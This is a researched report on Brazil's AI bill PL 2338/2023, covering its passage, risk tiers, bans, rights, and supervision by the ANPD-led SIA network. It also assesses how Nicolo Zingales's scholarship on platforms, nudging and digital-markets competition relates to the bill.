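# Nicolo Zingales and Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

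## The bill, and what Zingales has said about it

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill"). It classifies AI systems by the risk they pose to people, imposes duties on those who develop and use them, and gives rights to people affected by the systems' decisions. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, received it in March 2025 and has not yet voted on it.

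Nicolo Zingales is professor of information law and regulation at the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution. He has written about digital platforms, competition and data protection for more than a decade, and several of his recent works deal with AI. A limited search found no statement by him about the bill. His published work covers many of the questions the bill raises, but it is only indirect evidence of his position on the bill.

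### From the jurists' commission to the Senate vote

The bill grew out of a commission of jurists that the president of the Senate set up in 2022 to prepare for a *substitutivo* on AI, a text that replaces the wording of proposals already before the house. The commission took evidence in themed panels. According to minutes published by the Federal Senate, one panel covered civil liability, or who pays when a system causes harm. Another, on supervision, covered command and control, "responsive" regulation (the authority adjusts its response to how a firm behaves) and the debate over a regulator.

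Pacheco's bill followed in 2023. Its first article would set general national rules for the development, implementation and responsible use of AI systems (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*). Its stated objectives are to protect fundamental rights and guarantee safe and reliable systems, for the benefit of people, democracy and scientific development.

The Senate gave the matter to a temporary internal committee. According to the transcript of its seventh meeting in October 2023, Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the committee had up to 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' final report. It needed much longer, and the bill was still on its agenda in June 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024). By then, Senator Carlos Viana chaired the committee and Senator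 Eduardo Gomes was rapporteur, the member who drafts the version a committee votes on. The agenda marks the bill as "non-terminative", so the committee could not pass it on its own and the full Senate had to vote.

Gomes presented a substitute text on 24 April 2024, and the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) completed its comments two weeks later. In its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), the institute explained that the short deadline had forced it to pick a few points that were either simple or had a large impact. It also asked for much broader participation by citizens and business in deciding what kind of AI regulation suits Brazil. Senators later filed amendments, nearly 200 in all by the count of the news site Brasil de Fato (2024). The party groups then struck a deal, the committee approved the bill by symbolic vote (without an individual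 count), and the plenary took it up under an urgency procedure. Because its passage was negotiated, the Senate text is hard to read as any one school's idea of AI regulation.

Pacheco's 2023 text let the federal government choose which authority would enforce the law, whereas the 2024 Senate text gives the coordinating role to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, within a wider network of regulators.

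### The Chamber of Deputies, 2025 to December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Chamber formed a special committee to examine the bill in place of the several thematic committees that would otherwise each do so, and it held hearings during 2025. Its rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from the state of Paraíba. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) also submitted proposals. In its technical note, CGI.br calls the bill the country's main legislative proposal on AI and stresses that the bill's rights and duties apply to the whole chain of development, implementation and use.

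Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, said in an interview that he would work for a committee vote by 9 June 2026, and PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported that he expected a plenary vote by the end of the month. About a day after that report, on 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) gives his reasons as Ribeiro's unfinished report, other business blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the need for more talks between the two houses. Those talks matter because any changes the Chamber makes to a bill the Senate has passed go back to the Senate, so deputies have good reason to settle the wording with senators first.

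In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had delayed the vote further, until after the October elections. The start-up news outlet said this left companies in a regulatory vacuum, while they still had to meet the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Senate's news service also listed two newer AI bills that are narrower than PL 2338/2023, one on monitoring men who have attacked women and one on the governance of AI in the public sector.

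After the elections, the federal government took up the bill again. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026), published on 19 November, lists AI regulation among President Lula's priorities for the end of the year and says the bill is still waiting for a vote in the Chamber. On 2 December, Motta announced a three-week drive to clear pending votes before the recess, due to begin on 23 December. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, reports that the 2027 budget is among the main priorities, and that on the same day the Chamber approved urgent treatment for 16 bills. Those he describes cover harsher penalties for femicide, police access to platform users' data without a prior court order, and the taxation of data-centre services. If the Chamber does not vote on the AI bill before the recess,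 the vote will most likely fall to the newly elected and re-elected deputies who take office on 1 February 2027.

The Chamber did pass a different bill, on competition in digital markets, when it finished voting in early December (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*). The two bills are easy to confuse in news coverage, especially in connection with Zingales, because competition in digital markets is one of his main subjects. A comment from him on "the digital markets bill" would refer to this bill, not PL 2338/2023.

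### Zingales's field and posts

Zingales studied law at Ferrara and Bologna, then earned a doctorate in international economic law from Bocconi University in Milan in 2013. *Nicolo Zingales*, a profile on a Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) site, also lists postdoctoral periods at New York University and in Geneva. He then taught at Tilburg in the Netherlands and at Leeds and Sussex in England before settling at FGV.

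The journal articles listed in the same profile, which run up to 2023, show that Zingales came to artificial intelligence as a scholar of platforms and markets. The early ones are mostly about competition law and patents, with search engines as a recurring case. In 2015 he wrote about whether Brazil's approach to the liability of internet intermediaries, companies that carry or host what other people publish, could serve as a blueprint for the world. In 2017 he wrote about WhatsApp and the overlap between competition, data protection and consumer law, and in 2019 about antitrust intent and "algorithmic nudging", the use of software to steer people's choices. Artificial intelligence first appears in a title in 2022.

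He coordinates the centre for e-commerce at FGV's law school and belongs to the permanent faculty of its graduate programme in regulatory law, according to his FGV Direito Rio faculty page, *Nicolo Zingales*. He is also an affiliate scholar of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, whose page *Nicolo Zingales* lists him as director of CPDP LatAm, a Latin American conference on privacy and data protection, and of a forum on digital competition in the BRICS countries.

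Both pages describe him as a non-governmental adviser to CADE, Brazil's competition authority. FGV's page specifies that he advises on the International Competition Network, a forum where competition authorities from many countries work together. The role connects him to one of the public bodies with a stake in AI regulation, but it does not involve drafting or reviewing the AI bill.

### Direct statements and related work

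A direct statement here means something Zingales wrote or said about PL 2338/2023 itself, for example in an interview, an op-ed, a conference panel or a submission to a parliamentary consultation. Related work is what he has written, alone or with co-authors, on a question the bill raises, without assessing the bill. If he argues that platforms should carry heavier liability where the risk is greater, we learn something about how he thinks about risk, but not whether he thinks the bill classifies systems correctly or whether he would support it.

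Even a direct statement would need a date, because praise for one version of the bill can't be taken as praise for the next. In late 2023, "the bill" meant Pacheco's text. In May 2024 it probably meant Gomes's substitute, and since December 2024 it has meant the Senate text, which Ribeiro's report may yet change again.

The search for this report has so far found no direct statements by Zingales about the bill, but it was too small to show that there are none. It consisted of three web searches and one news search, in Portuguese or on his name alone, and most results were judged by short extracts. It did not cover English or Italian sources, and it included no separate search of op-eds, conference panels or submissions to the Senate and the Chamber. Zingales directs a Latin American data protection conference, so it would not be surprising if he had discussed the region's best-known AI bill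 in public. The search could also have missed a passing comment in a longer article.

A few items could be mistaken for Zingales's comments on the bill. The jurists' panel on civil liability heard four speakers, including Nelson Rosenvald of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies. Zingales is affiliated with the same institute, but he was not one of the four, and Rosenvald's evidence can't be taken as his. The speakers on the commission's other panels have not been checked. Zingales also wrote a chapter on unlawful nudging with E. Bakonyi for a 2024 book of contributions to a "commission of jurists", but that was a separate commission responsible for updating Brazil's Civil Code.

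The most promising lead is a 2025 chapter by Zingales and H. Almeida Bazan on generative AI, market concentration and the "narrow corridor" of open source, a phrase from its title. It appeared in a Brazilian volume on AI and regulatory challenges, after the Senate text was available. A discussion of the bill would be natural there, but the title alone doesn't establish one, so the chapter counts as related work until someone finds a passage about the bill.

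The rest of the related work, as FGV Direito Rio lists it, falls into two groups. On AI, data and risk there are:

- an article of 2022 on data protection and AI inequalities in Latin America, and two later ones on data governance in the region, all with Luca Belli;
- a chapter of 2024 on regulating facial recognition in Brazil, with Belli and W. Gaspar;
- an article on risk-based liability for platforms under Brazil's internet law, with D. Dias, Belli, Gaspar and Y. Curzi;
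- an article of 2025 on regulating platforms according to contextual risk, with Almeida Bazan and L. Milena Barbosa.

In 2023, Zingales wrote a short piece on his own about the European Union's Digital Services Act and "meta-regulation", in which firms manage their own risks and the authority supervises how they do it. In a 2022 study, he and B. Renzetti reviewed Brazil's experience with mergers in digital platform ecosystems.

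A co-authored paper is fair evidence of what Zingales was willing to put his name to, but not of which author wrote a given sentence. Belli, his most frequent co-author on this list, is also a colleague at FGV, and work on AI regulation that Belli publishes without him represents Belli's views alone. FGV and its professors don't speak for each other either. A notice on the faculty page states that what staff say in the media represents their own opinions and not necessarily the institution's position. Luigi Zingales, the University of Chicago economist, also writes about competition and large technology companies, so a search for "Zingales" and "big tech" will often return results about him instead.

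## Duties graded by risk, and the rights of affected people

The Senate text bans some uses of AI as "excessive risk" and allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses under stricter duties. Zingales's related work on platform risk, facial recognition and manipulation is relevant to this part of the bill.

Eduardo Gomes, the Senate rapporteur, set out the articles in a draft of 28 November 2024. Senators changed parts of it before the committee voted a week later, so its clauses may differ from the Senate text. According to Senado Federal, the plenary then changed only the wording of article 44.

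### How the bill sorts AI uses

Risk classification starts with a preliminary assessment (article 12), in which a company estimates the risk class of its own system before putting it on the market or into use. Pacheco's 2023 bill, which the policy archive AGORA carries in English as *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), required this assessment for every system. Under the Senate text, a company "may" do one. The new article treats the assessment as good practice and offers companies benefits for doing it, such as priority in conformity checks. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups, quotes the article in *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), a briefing for deputies.

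The rapporteur, Gomes, made the assessment optional when he partly accepted an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli. But in *Complementação de Voto*, the report that came with the November draft, he rejected an amendment to delete the assessment, saying it was important for classifying risk. The assessment is still mandatory for generative AI, according to *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of slides on the bill from the Câmara dos Deputados.

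A company that skips the assessment still has the high-risk duties, because they depend on how the system is used. But it may not notice that they apply, and regulators lose an early record of its reasoning. The coalition wants the assessment to be mandatory again, with a lighter version for small firms. It argues that this would not harm research, because the bill already exempts systems not yet on the market. Renan Gaya of the federal Ministry of Management made a similar request at a Chamber hearing on 16 September 2025, according to the summary Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) wrote for the special committee in *Informação Técnica*. He also wanted the authority to publish a simplified official method within two years.

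Article 13 contains the bans. Nobody may develop, deploy or use an AI system:

- with the purpose of inducing people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, or of exploiting their vulnerabilities to that end;
- with the purpose of judging people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit an offence;
- with the purpose of enabling the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
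- as a public authority, to give people a universal score for access to goods, services and public policies, where the scoring is illegitimate or disproportionate;
- in autonomous weapons;
- for live biometric identification at a distance in spaces open to the public, apart from four exceptions.

The words "with the purpose of" limit the first three bans. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that intent is hard to prove, and that a tool capable of generating abuse images would be lawful as long as nobody built it for that. Gomes's November draft banned such tools whatever the developer intended, but the Senate text applies the purpose requirement to them too.

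The classes also overlap. The bill bans estimating a person's risk of offending, but its high-risk category includes administrative investigations that predict offences by profiling individuals. A regulator would have to decide where the ban ends and the high-risk category begins. The coalition would resolve this by moving that kind of prediction into the prohibited class.

### The high-risk list and the dispute over its criteria

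Article 14 lists purposes and contexts of use, taking into account the likelihood and severity of harm to people. These include safety components in critical infrastructure, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles, help for judges in establishing facts and applying the law, police analysis of large data sets, and emotion recognition. The November draft also listed student selection, recruitment and dismissal, emergency calls and border control, and it excluded systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the result.

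Later versions of the bill removed some uses from the high-risk list. The 2023 bill classed credit scoring and biometric identification systems in general as high-risk. The November draft still included systems that recommend content on a large scale to keep people online for longer, but the Senate text does not. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants credit scoring and content recommendation back on the list. Industry has argued for a narrower list. At the September hearing, Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecoms companies, argued that AI used to manage a network should not count as high-risk merely because the network is critical infrastructure.

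Article 15 gives the SIA, the network of regulators that the bill would create, criteria for adding new uses to the list. Gomes listed eleven in November, and meeting any one of them was enough. They included a high potential for material or moral harm, significant effects on a vulnerable group, the reversibility of the damage, a record of past harm, and how hard the system is to explain or audit.

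At the same hearing, Jonathan Goudinho, who handles government relations for IBM Brasil, raised the main objection to these criteria. He called terms such as "harmful potential" and "reversibility" very elastic. In his reading, article 15 also qualifies the list in article 14, so vague criteria would leave companies unsure about uses the bill already names. He asked for minimum standards, scales of severity or probability like those in ordinary risk management, and explicit consideration of context and of what a company can do to reduce the risk. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, agreed that the definitions should be more precise, according to Carneiro and Fernandes.

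Nobody at the hearing answered Goudinho directly, but defenders of the text had already given reasons for flexible criteria. Coalizão Direitos na Rede had argued a month earlier that a fixed list would fall behind the technology. It pointed out that article 16 requires regulators to allow public participation and analyse the impact of the rule before adding a use, lets affected industries comment, and allows a transition period for new cases. Gomes had argued in 2024 that detailed rules from regulators, who would have to account for their decisions, would limit the regulators' discretion and give investors more certainty than a static law.

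These replies address how regulators would decide, but IBM's complaint is that the law gives regulators too little guidance for deciding. Even with public consultation, a hospital or a bank would not know how irreversible a harm has to be. Gomes's draft already included part of what IBM requested, since its criteria covered the probability of harm and the measures taken against it, but it lacked the scales. Adding them, in the law or soon afterwards in regulation, would meet IBM's objection and still allow the list to change.

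High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment (article 25), a documented study of their effects on fundamental rights and of measures to reduce the harm. Under the November draft, companies had to complete the assessment before the system reached the market, share it with the authorities and update it throughout the system's life. It had to record the risks, the benefits and how well the safeguards worked. If an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights emerged later, companies had to report it immediately.

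The duty falls on both the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Goudinho saw a problem in this for general models. A company may offer a language model through a programming interface to one customer who uses it in a shop and another who uses it for medical diagnosis. He argued that the deployer controls the final risk, so the developer's job should be to give the deployer what it needs for a good assessment. The draft partly addressed this by adjusting the duty to each company's role and letting companies request information from one another.

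### The rights of affected people

An affected person is anyone on whom an AI system has an effect, including people who never use it themselves. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Rol de Direitos* (2025) quotes the articles that set out their rights:

| Right | Article | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| To know that one is interacting with an AI system | 5 | All, except those solely for cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
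| To privacy and the protection of personal data | 5 | All |
| To freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination, and to correction of such bias | 5 | All |
| To an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction | 6 | High-risk only |
| To contest it and ask for a review | 6 | High-risk only |
| To human review of decisions | 6 | High-risk only |

The rights of people affected by high-risk systems have limits. Companies can withhold trade secrets from an explanation, and the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Article 8 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but if oversight is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the company must put effective alternatives in place instead. The coalition would keep such a system off the market.

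The 2023 bill gave everyone affected by an AI system a right to an explanation, normally within fifteen days, and let people contest any decision that had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests. These rights therefore depended more on the effect on the person than on the system's risk class. Gomes removed the legal-effects test for the stronger rights and duties, arguing that a purely risk-based scheme would be more predictable.

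The list makes the bill predictable, but people whose cases fall outside it have fewer rights. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of her credit score, the bill gives her the general rights in article 5. However serious the refusal is for her, she has a right to an explanation under article 6 only if regulators treat that credit as an essential service. She could still rely on existing data protection law, which article 5 preserves. Coalizão Direitos na Rede proposes extending the article 6 rights to anyone who shows danger or actual damage, whatever the system's risk class.

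The research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil asks for a further right, to object to the use of personal data for training AI, in its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). Data protection law already contains a right to object, but the group says that this right works poorly in practice. It names X, LinkedIn and Meta among the companies that began using people's data for training by default.

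### From platform risk to AI risk

Two of Zingales's co-written works deal with platforms and risk. The first calls in its title for "progressive risk-based liability". It concerns the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, whose original general rule made a platform liable for users' posts only if it disobeyed a court order to remove them. FGV Direito Rio lists the article in *Civilistica* in 2024 and an English chapter in a Routledge handbook in 2026. The second, *Dimensões de plataformas digitais e regulação conforme risco contextual* (2025), concerns regulating platforms according to "contextual risk".

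The titles support only a modest conclusion, that Zingales has endorsed the view that a platform's liability should vary with risk and that he treats context as relevant to regulation. They do not define contextual risk or state the premises of either argument. The phrase would ordinarily mean that the same function can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, but the article may use it more narrowly.

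Even in that ordinary sense, the idea applies only partly to AI systems. It fits article 14 well, because that article classifies purposes and contexts of use. Virgílio Almeida, a professor emeritus at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, argued at the September hearing that the risk depends on the use, since the same facial recognition algorithms can be used to provide a public service or to identify military targets.

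The fit is worse where several companies share control. A platform runs the service on which the harm occurs, so it can usually see the context and change it. The developer of a general AI model often can't, as in IBM's example of the shop and the medical diagnosis. If responsibility rose with contextual risk, the law would then need a second rule to divide it between developer and deployer. General models also have no single context to classify. The November draft used a separate concept for them, "systemic risk", meaning potential harm from general-purpose and generative systems with a significant impact on fundamental rights.

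Liability and impact assessment also differ in legal method. Liability determines who pays after harm has occurred, whereas the impact assessment is a duty that applies beforehand. Someone can want heavier liability for risky services and still think compulsory assessments are a waste of money, or the reverse. The 2024 article is about liability, so it gives little indication of what Zingales would think of the bill's article 25. The 2025 article, which has "regulation" in its title, is closer to the bill's method.

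The bill also does not fully cover online platforms, the subject Zingales knows best. The Senate text removed content recommendation from the high-risk list, and the Chamber's slides mark online content moderation as outside the law. An argument for grading platforms by risk might lead him to criticise that gap or, equally, to prefer a separate law for platforms. Neither title shows which view he holds.

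### Police use of live facial recognition

In April 2025 a false alert from Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera network, led police to mistake an 80-year-old man for a wanted rapist. They held him for ten hours, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025). The case is a useful test of article 13, which bans live biometric identification in public spaces and then allows it in four situations:

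- **Criminal investigations and proceedings.** A judge must give prior, reasoned authorisation. There must be reasonable signs that the person took part in an offence, no other available way to get the evidence, and an offence above the lowest category of seriousness.
- **Searches and emergencies.** Police may look for victims and missing people, or respond to a serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety.
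- **Crimes in progress.** The crime must carry a prison sentence of more than two years, and police must inform a judge immediately.
- **Fugitives and court orders.** Police may recapture fugitives, carry out arrest warrants and enforce restrictive measures ordered by a court.

If the Senate text had been in force, police could have relied on the last exception. It requires a court to have ordered the arrest of the person they are looking for, but no judge has to approve the scanning of everyone else. Since there are always outstanding warrants, a city could try to justify running its cameras all the time. The main protection would be the general requirement that use be proportionate and strictly necessary, with judicial control and a public official reviewing the algorithm's match. Pacheco's 2023 version also required a specific federal law, and the official had to review the match before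 taking any action against the person. The Senate text keeps the review but drops the words about timing and the requirement of a federal law.

Critics think the exceptions undo the ban. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that researchers at the federal public defender's office and CESeC, a research centre on public security, think the text works in practice as a broad authorisation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede adds that the bill gives no risk class or governance rules for the permitted uses, and it wants a complete ban for public security. The complaint about missing rules may go too far, because the November draft required an impact assessment before public bodies used biometric identification. If that clause survived, it would also cover police cameras.

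Ribeiro, by contrast, called the Senate text "too restrictive" and said that limits on facial recognition would affect public security, Transparência Brasil reported in December 2025. The campaigners reply that the exceptions already cover every current police use in Brazil. If they are right, Ribeiro would mostly be loosening the conditions on those exceptions, such as the need for a judge's prior approval in investigations. Removing these conditions would leave little of the ban, because they would separate targeted searches from routine surveillance.

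Zingales's 2024 chapter with Belli and Gaspar, "Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil", treats the technology as a problem for regulation. Its title would suit a chapter in favour of a ban, a moratorium or a licensing scheme, so there is not yet any basis for saying where the three agree or disagree with article 13. That would depend on whether they would let police scan crowds at all, and whether a judge would have to approve it first. The chapter came out after Pacheco's bill, so it could also comment directly on an earlier version of the rule.

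### Manipulation and consent

Zingales and Bakonyi have written several pieces on nudging, or steering people's choices. The 2024 chapter on unlawful nudging places it among "defects of legal transactions", which in Brazilian civil law are flaws such as error, fraud or coercion that generally allow a person to have an agreement annulled. A 2025 chapter, again going by the title FGV Direito Rio lists, proposes making nudging voidable to protect "informational self-determination", a person's control over their own data.

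Article 13 of the bill bans systems whose purpose is to induce harmful behaviour, and the harm must be to health, safety or another fundamental right. Voidability is a remedy for the individual. Someone whom a website had steered into sharing data or signing a contract could ask a court to undo that act without getting the whole system banned. This comparison is an inference from the titles, not a position Zingales has stated, but it suggests that the two approaches could work side by side. Annulment might help in everyday cases where the manipulation is real but the system's purpose is hard to prove. It would do little for someone whom a system had induced to harm themselves, because there may be no agreement to annul.

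## Supervision, market power and the European model

The Senate text leaves enforcement to the SIA, the network of regulators that the ANPD would coordinate. Zingales has not assessed that arrangement in any known work, but in a 2025 paper he took a position on the similar question of which authority should regulate large digital platforms. The paper is related work, like his writing on open source, European platform law and Latin American data governance.

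### How the SIA would work

Most supervision would stay with the agencies that already regulate each sector, as Brasil de Fato reported. For example, the Central Bank would oversee AI in banking, and ANATEL would oversee it in telecoms. According to Palma (2025), in *Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA*, a legal opinion on the bill, the ANPD would also issue general rules on AI for the whole country and act as "residual regulator", supervising any economic activity that has no regulator of its own.

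In late 2024, two senators, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, tried to delete the residual power. They argued that the text granted it twice and concentrated too much power in one authority. Gomes, the rapporteur, replied that the power only filled a gap, and he partly accepted their amendments to make that clear. He refused to give business confederations three seats in the SIA because he saw the SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interest groups.

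On 8 December 2025, President Lula's government sent Congress a separate bill on the system. A likely reason is that under Brazil's constitution only the president may propose laws that create federal bodies, so a system designed by senators could face a court challenge. In *Indicação nº 121/2025*, Marques Junior (2025) reproduces the new bill's text, notes that it changes what PL 2338/2023 provides, and asks the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers for an opinion.

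The largest change is a new political body above the regulators, the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. The council would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and the sectoral agencies to carry out. It would have to consult them first but could reject their advice. It could also require regulators to consider adding a use to the high-risk list, although they would still make the decision. The ANPD would keep its residual role and its power to write binding rules on matters such as impact assessments and serious incidents. Even so, with up to five ministers and one regulator on the council, the government of the day would have considerable influence over AI supervision.

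The place of CADE, the competition authority, is less settled. Gomes's draft of April 2024 made it a member of the SIA, although under the wrong name, which CADE (2024) corrected in its comments to the Senate. The government's bill doesn't name CADE as a member, but it adopts two of CADE's requests in almost the same words. SIA bodies would have to tell CADE immediately about anything that might be relevant to competition law. CADE could also order developers to open the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems if it needed the data to investigate concrete signs of an offence.

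CADE took both ideas from the EU AI Act but went further. The European law requires the authorities that check AI products to report such information once a year and gives those authorities the data access. CADE asked for immediate reports and its own access. It worried that pricing algorithms could help competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and that kind of coordination is hard to detect by traditional means.

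### Who should lead it

In May 2024, the ANPD argued that AI cuts across sectors, so Brazil needs a central body to harmonise the rules, and that its own mandate made it the most suitable one (ANPD, 2024). It had also objected to a separate AI regulator, whose powers would overlap with its own. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and Da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities*, describe the choice of the ANPD as a pragmatic use of expertise that Brazil already has.

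With so many regulators involved, they also expect conflicting decisions, overlapping powers and heavy bureaucracy, as has happened with the enforcement of European data protection law. They suggest that AI might need a constitutional amendment similar to the one Congress passed in 2022, which gave the federal government power over data protection. This second concern is less convincing, because the constitution already lets the federal government legislate on information technology. The president's exclusive right to propose new federal bodies looks like the more serious legal risk.

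Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, proposed a different system at the Chamber's hearing of 16 September 2025. As Carneiro and Fernandes summarise it, the members of the SIA would elect a coordinator from among themselves for two years. The coordinator would harmonise rules and share good practice, while the sectoral agencies would regulate their own sectors. In sectors without an agency, the relevant ministry would create a department to regulate them. Kaufman argued that neither the ANPD nor any other central agency could know enough to regulate so many different sectors. She wanted the agencies to have the final say in their own fields, to avoid conflicts with the ANPD.

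She is right that a data protection authority has no special knowledge of medical devices or credit risk. But the Senate text already leaves much of that work to sectoral agencies, so the practical disagreement is over the general rules and the sectors that nobody regulates. A coordinator that changed every two years would struggle to build specialist staff. Ministries are also closer to day-to-day politics than agencies, and some would end up supervising AI they had bought themselves.

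Three months later, the government's bill partly met Kaufman's demand by spelling out the agencies' powers to regulate, inspect and punish in their own fields. But it kept the ANPD's general rules and residual role, which she wanted to remove.

### Zingales and Sadami on digital markets

Brazil has had a similar dispute over competition in digital markets. Zingales and Sadami (2025), in *Yellow Paper on Ex Ante Antitrust Regulation in Brazil*, support ex ante rules for the most powerful platforms, duties that apply before an authority has proved any abuse. They think ordinary competition enforcement can't deal with firms whose services, data and users reinforce one another across many markets.

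Zingales and Sadami base part of their argument on CADE's record. CADE opened 23 investigations into anti-competitive conduct in digital markets between 2011 and April 2023. It quickly imposed interim measures on iFood, a Brazilian delivery platform, and Gympass, which sells fitness benefits to employers, and both cases ended in settlements. But it closed its Google Shopping case after a deeply divided vote, although authorities in Europe and the United States had treated the same conduct very differently. Zingales and Sadami see this as a sign of limited resources and a tendency to treat large technology companies leniently.

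They compare two bills:

| | Bill 2,768/2022 | Bill 4,675/2025, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | ANATEL | CADE, with a new digital markets unit |
| Firms covered | Platforms with at least R$70 million in annual revenue from services to Brazilian users | Firms that CADE designates as systemically relevant, with revenue above R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil |
| Duties | A common set in the law, to which ANATEL can add | Chosen by CADE's tribunal for each firm |
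| Underlying model | Access to telecoms networks | Competition law |

The first bill's threshold would have covered more than 200 companies. The bill was based on the assumption that ANATEL's experience of making telephone networks connect to each other would apply to platforms. Critics replied that platforms get their power from design choices that exploit network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it), not from scarce infrastructure. CADE also opposed ANATEL's bid to lead, arguing that its own experience across many sectors made it the better choice.

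Zingales and Sadami prefer the CADE-centred bill, which they find more coherent and better in its procedural safeguards. But they criticise it for not defining its aims and for allowing obligations to last ten years, "an eternity in digital markets". They also see some value in the older bill's attempt to bring the constitution's wider economic principles into competition policy.

Their recommendations are mostly about how the regulator should work:

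- Regulators should review obligations regularly, adjust them as markets change and give them expiry dates.
- They should set objective criteria for choosing firms, and hold public hearings before designating a firm or imposing duties.
- Civil society should take part throughout, and qualified researchers should be able to get data from the regulated firms.
- CADE needs enough skilled staff, without draining its ordinary enforcement, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.
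- Officials should admit the limits of their knowledge, use market studies to learn, and be able to issue orders to a whole market segment where many firms contribute to a problem.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US-based research centre, argues that Brazil is acting too soon. It judges competition policy by its effect on consumers and prefers case-by-case enforcement to broad rules. ICLE's *Digital Overreach* cites CADE's December 2025 settlements with Apple and Google. Apple agreed to allow rival app stores and payment systems, and Google agreed to stop requiring phone makers to install its other apps to get access to its Play Store. In ICLE's view, existing law had therefore already achieved the bill's aims.

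ICLE also cites evidence from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes ex ante duties on the largest platforms. After changes to Google Maps, for example, search queries rose by 21% without bringing more traffic to competing services. This result is a reason to test each obligation, but it doesn't show that every ex ante duty will fail. Another ICLE figure, a 5.5% loss to consumers, is an estimate of the effect of removing Amazon's own-brand products altogether, which is more drastic than banning Amazon from favouring them.

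Zingales and Sadami wrote their paper before the settlements, so they do not answer ICLE's main argument. CADE's interim president, Diogo Thomson de Andrade, answered it at a hearing on 7 December 2026, reported in Câmara dos Deputados' *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*. He said that CADE's existing tools had not worked fast enough and that it was hard to negotiate with companies that had great economic power and could go to court. The settlements show that CADE can win concessions, but not that it can do so before competitors have left the market. Zingales and Sadami's argument on timing is stronger, although ICLE's evidence supports the two scholars' call for frequent review.

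The Chamber passed a revised version of Bill 4,675/2025 on 3 December 2026 and sent it to the Senate. According to Câmara dos Deputados, the new text adds an advisory council with academics and NGOs, which partly provides the participation that Zingales and Sadami wanted. Deputies rejected an amendment to limit designation to the company under investigation instead of its whole group. ICLE had wanted to narrow designation further, to specific services.

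The paper does not discuss PL 2338/2023 or AI supervision. It mentions the ANPD, alongside CADE, ANATEL and the consumer authority, in connection with a Finance Ministry proposal for a forum on digital platforms. Zingales and Sadami prefer CADE to ANATEL for reasons specific to competition law, so their choice does not show whether Zingales would side with the ANPD or with Kaufman on AI.

### Open models and market concentration

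Zingales's 2025 chapter with Almeida Bazan connects concentration in generative AI with open source, the practice of releasing software or models for others to use and modify. The "narrow corridor" in its title suggests that smaller developers can compete through open source, but with difficulty. The phrase may also allude to a 2019 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty depends on a balance between state and society. Neither reading shows which rules Zingales and Almeida Bazan would want for open models.

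The bill's rules for open models are vague. Jonathan Goudinho of IBM told the September hearing that the Senate text provides for simplified rules for open models and public-interest projects but leaves the details to later regulation. Articles 29 to 33 require developers of general-purpose generative AI to assess risks, write documentation and publish summaries of their training data. Goudinho read these duties as covering free and open models, whatever their purpose or the developer's size.

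Gomes had read them more narrowly in 2024, as duties for systems with systemic risk. But he rejected an amendment to exempt open and free formats outside the high-risk class, arguing that the bill already had a broad exemption for scientific research. That exemption doesn't cover a start-up that releases an open model for commercial use.

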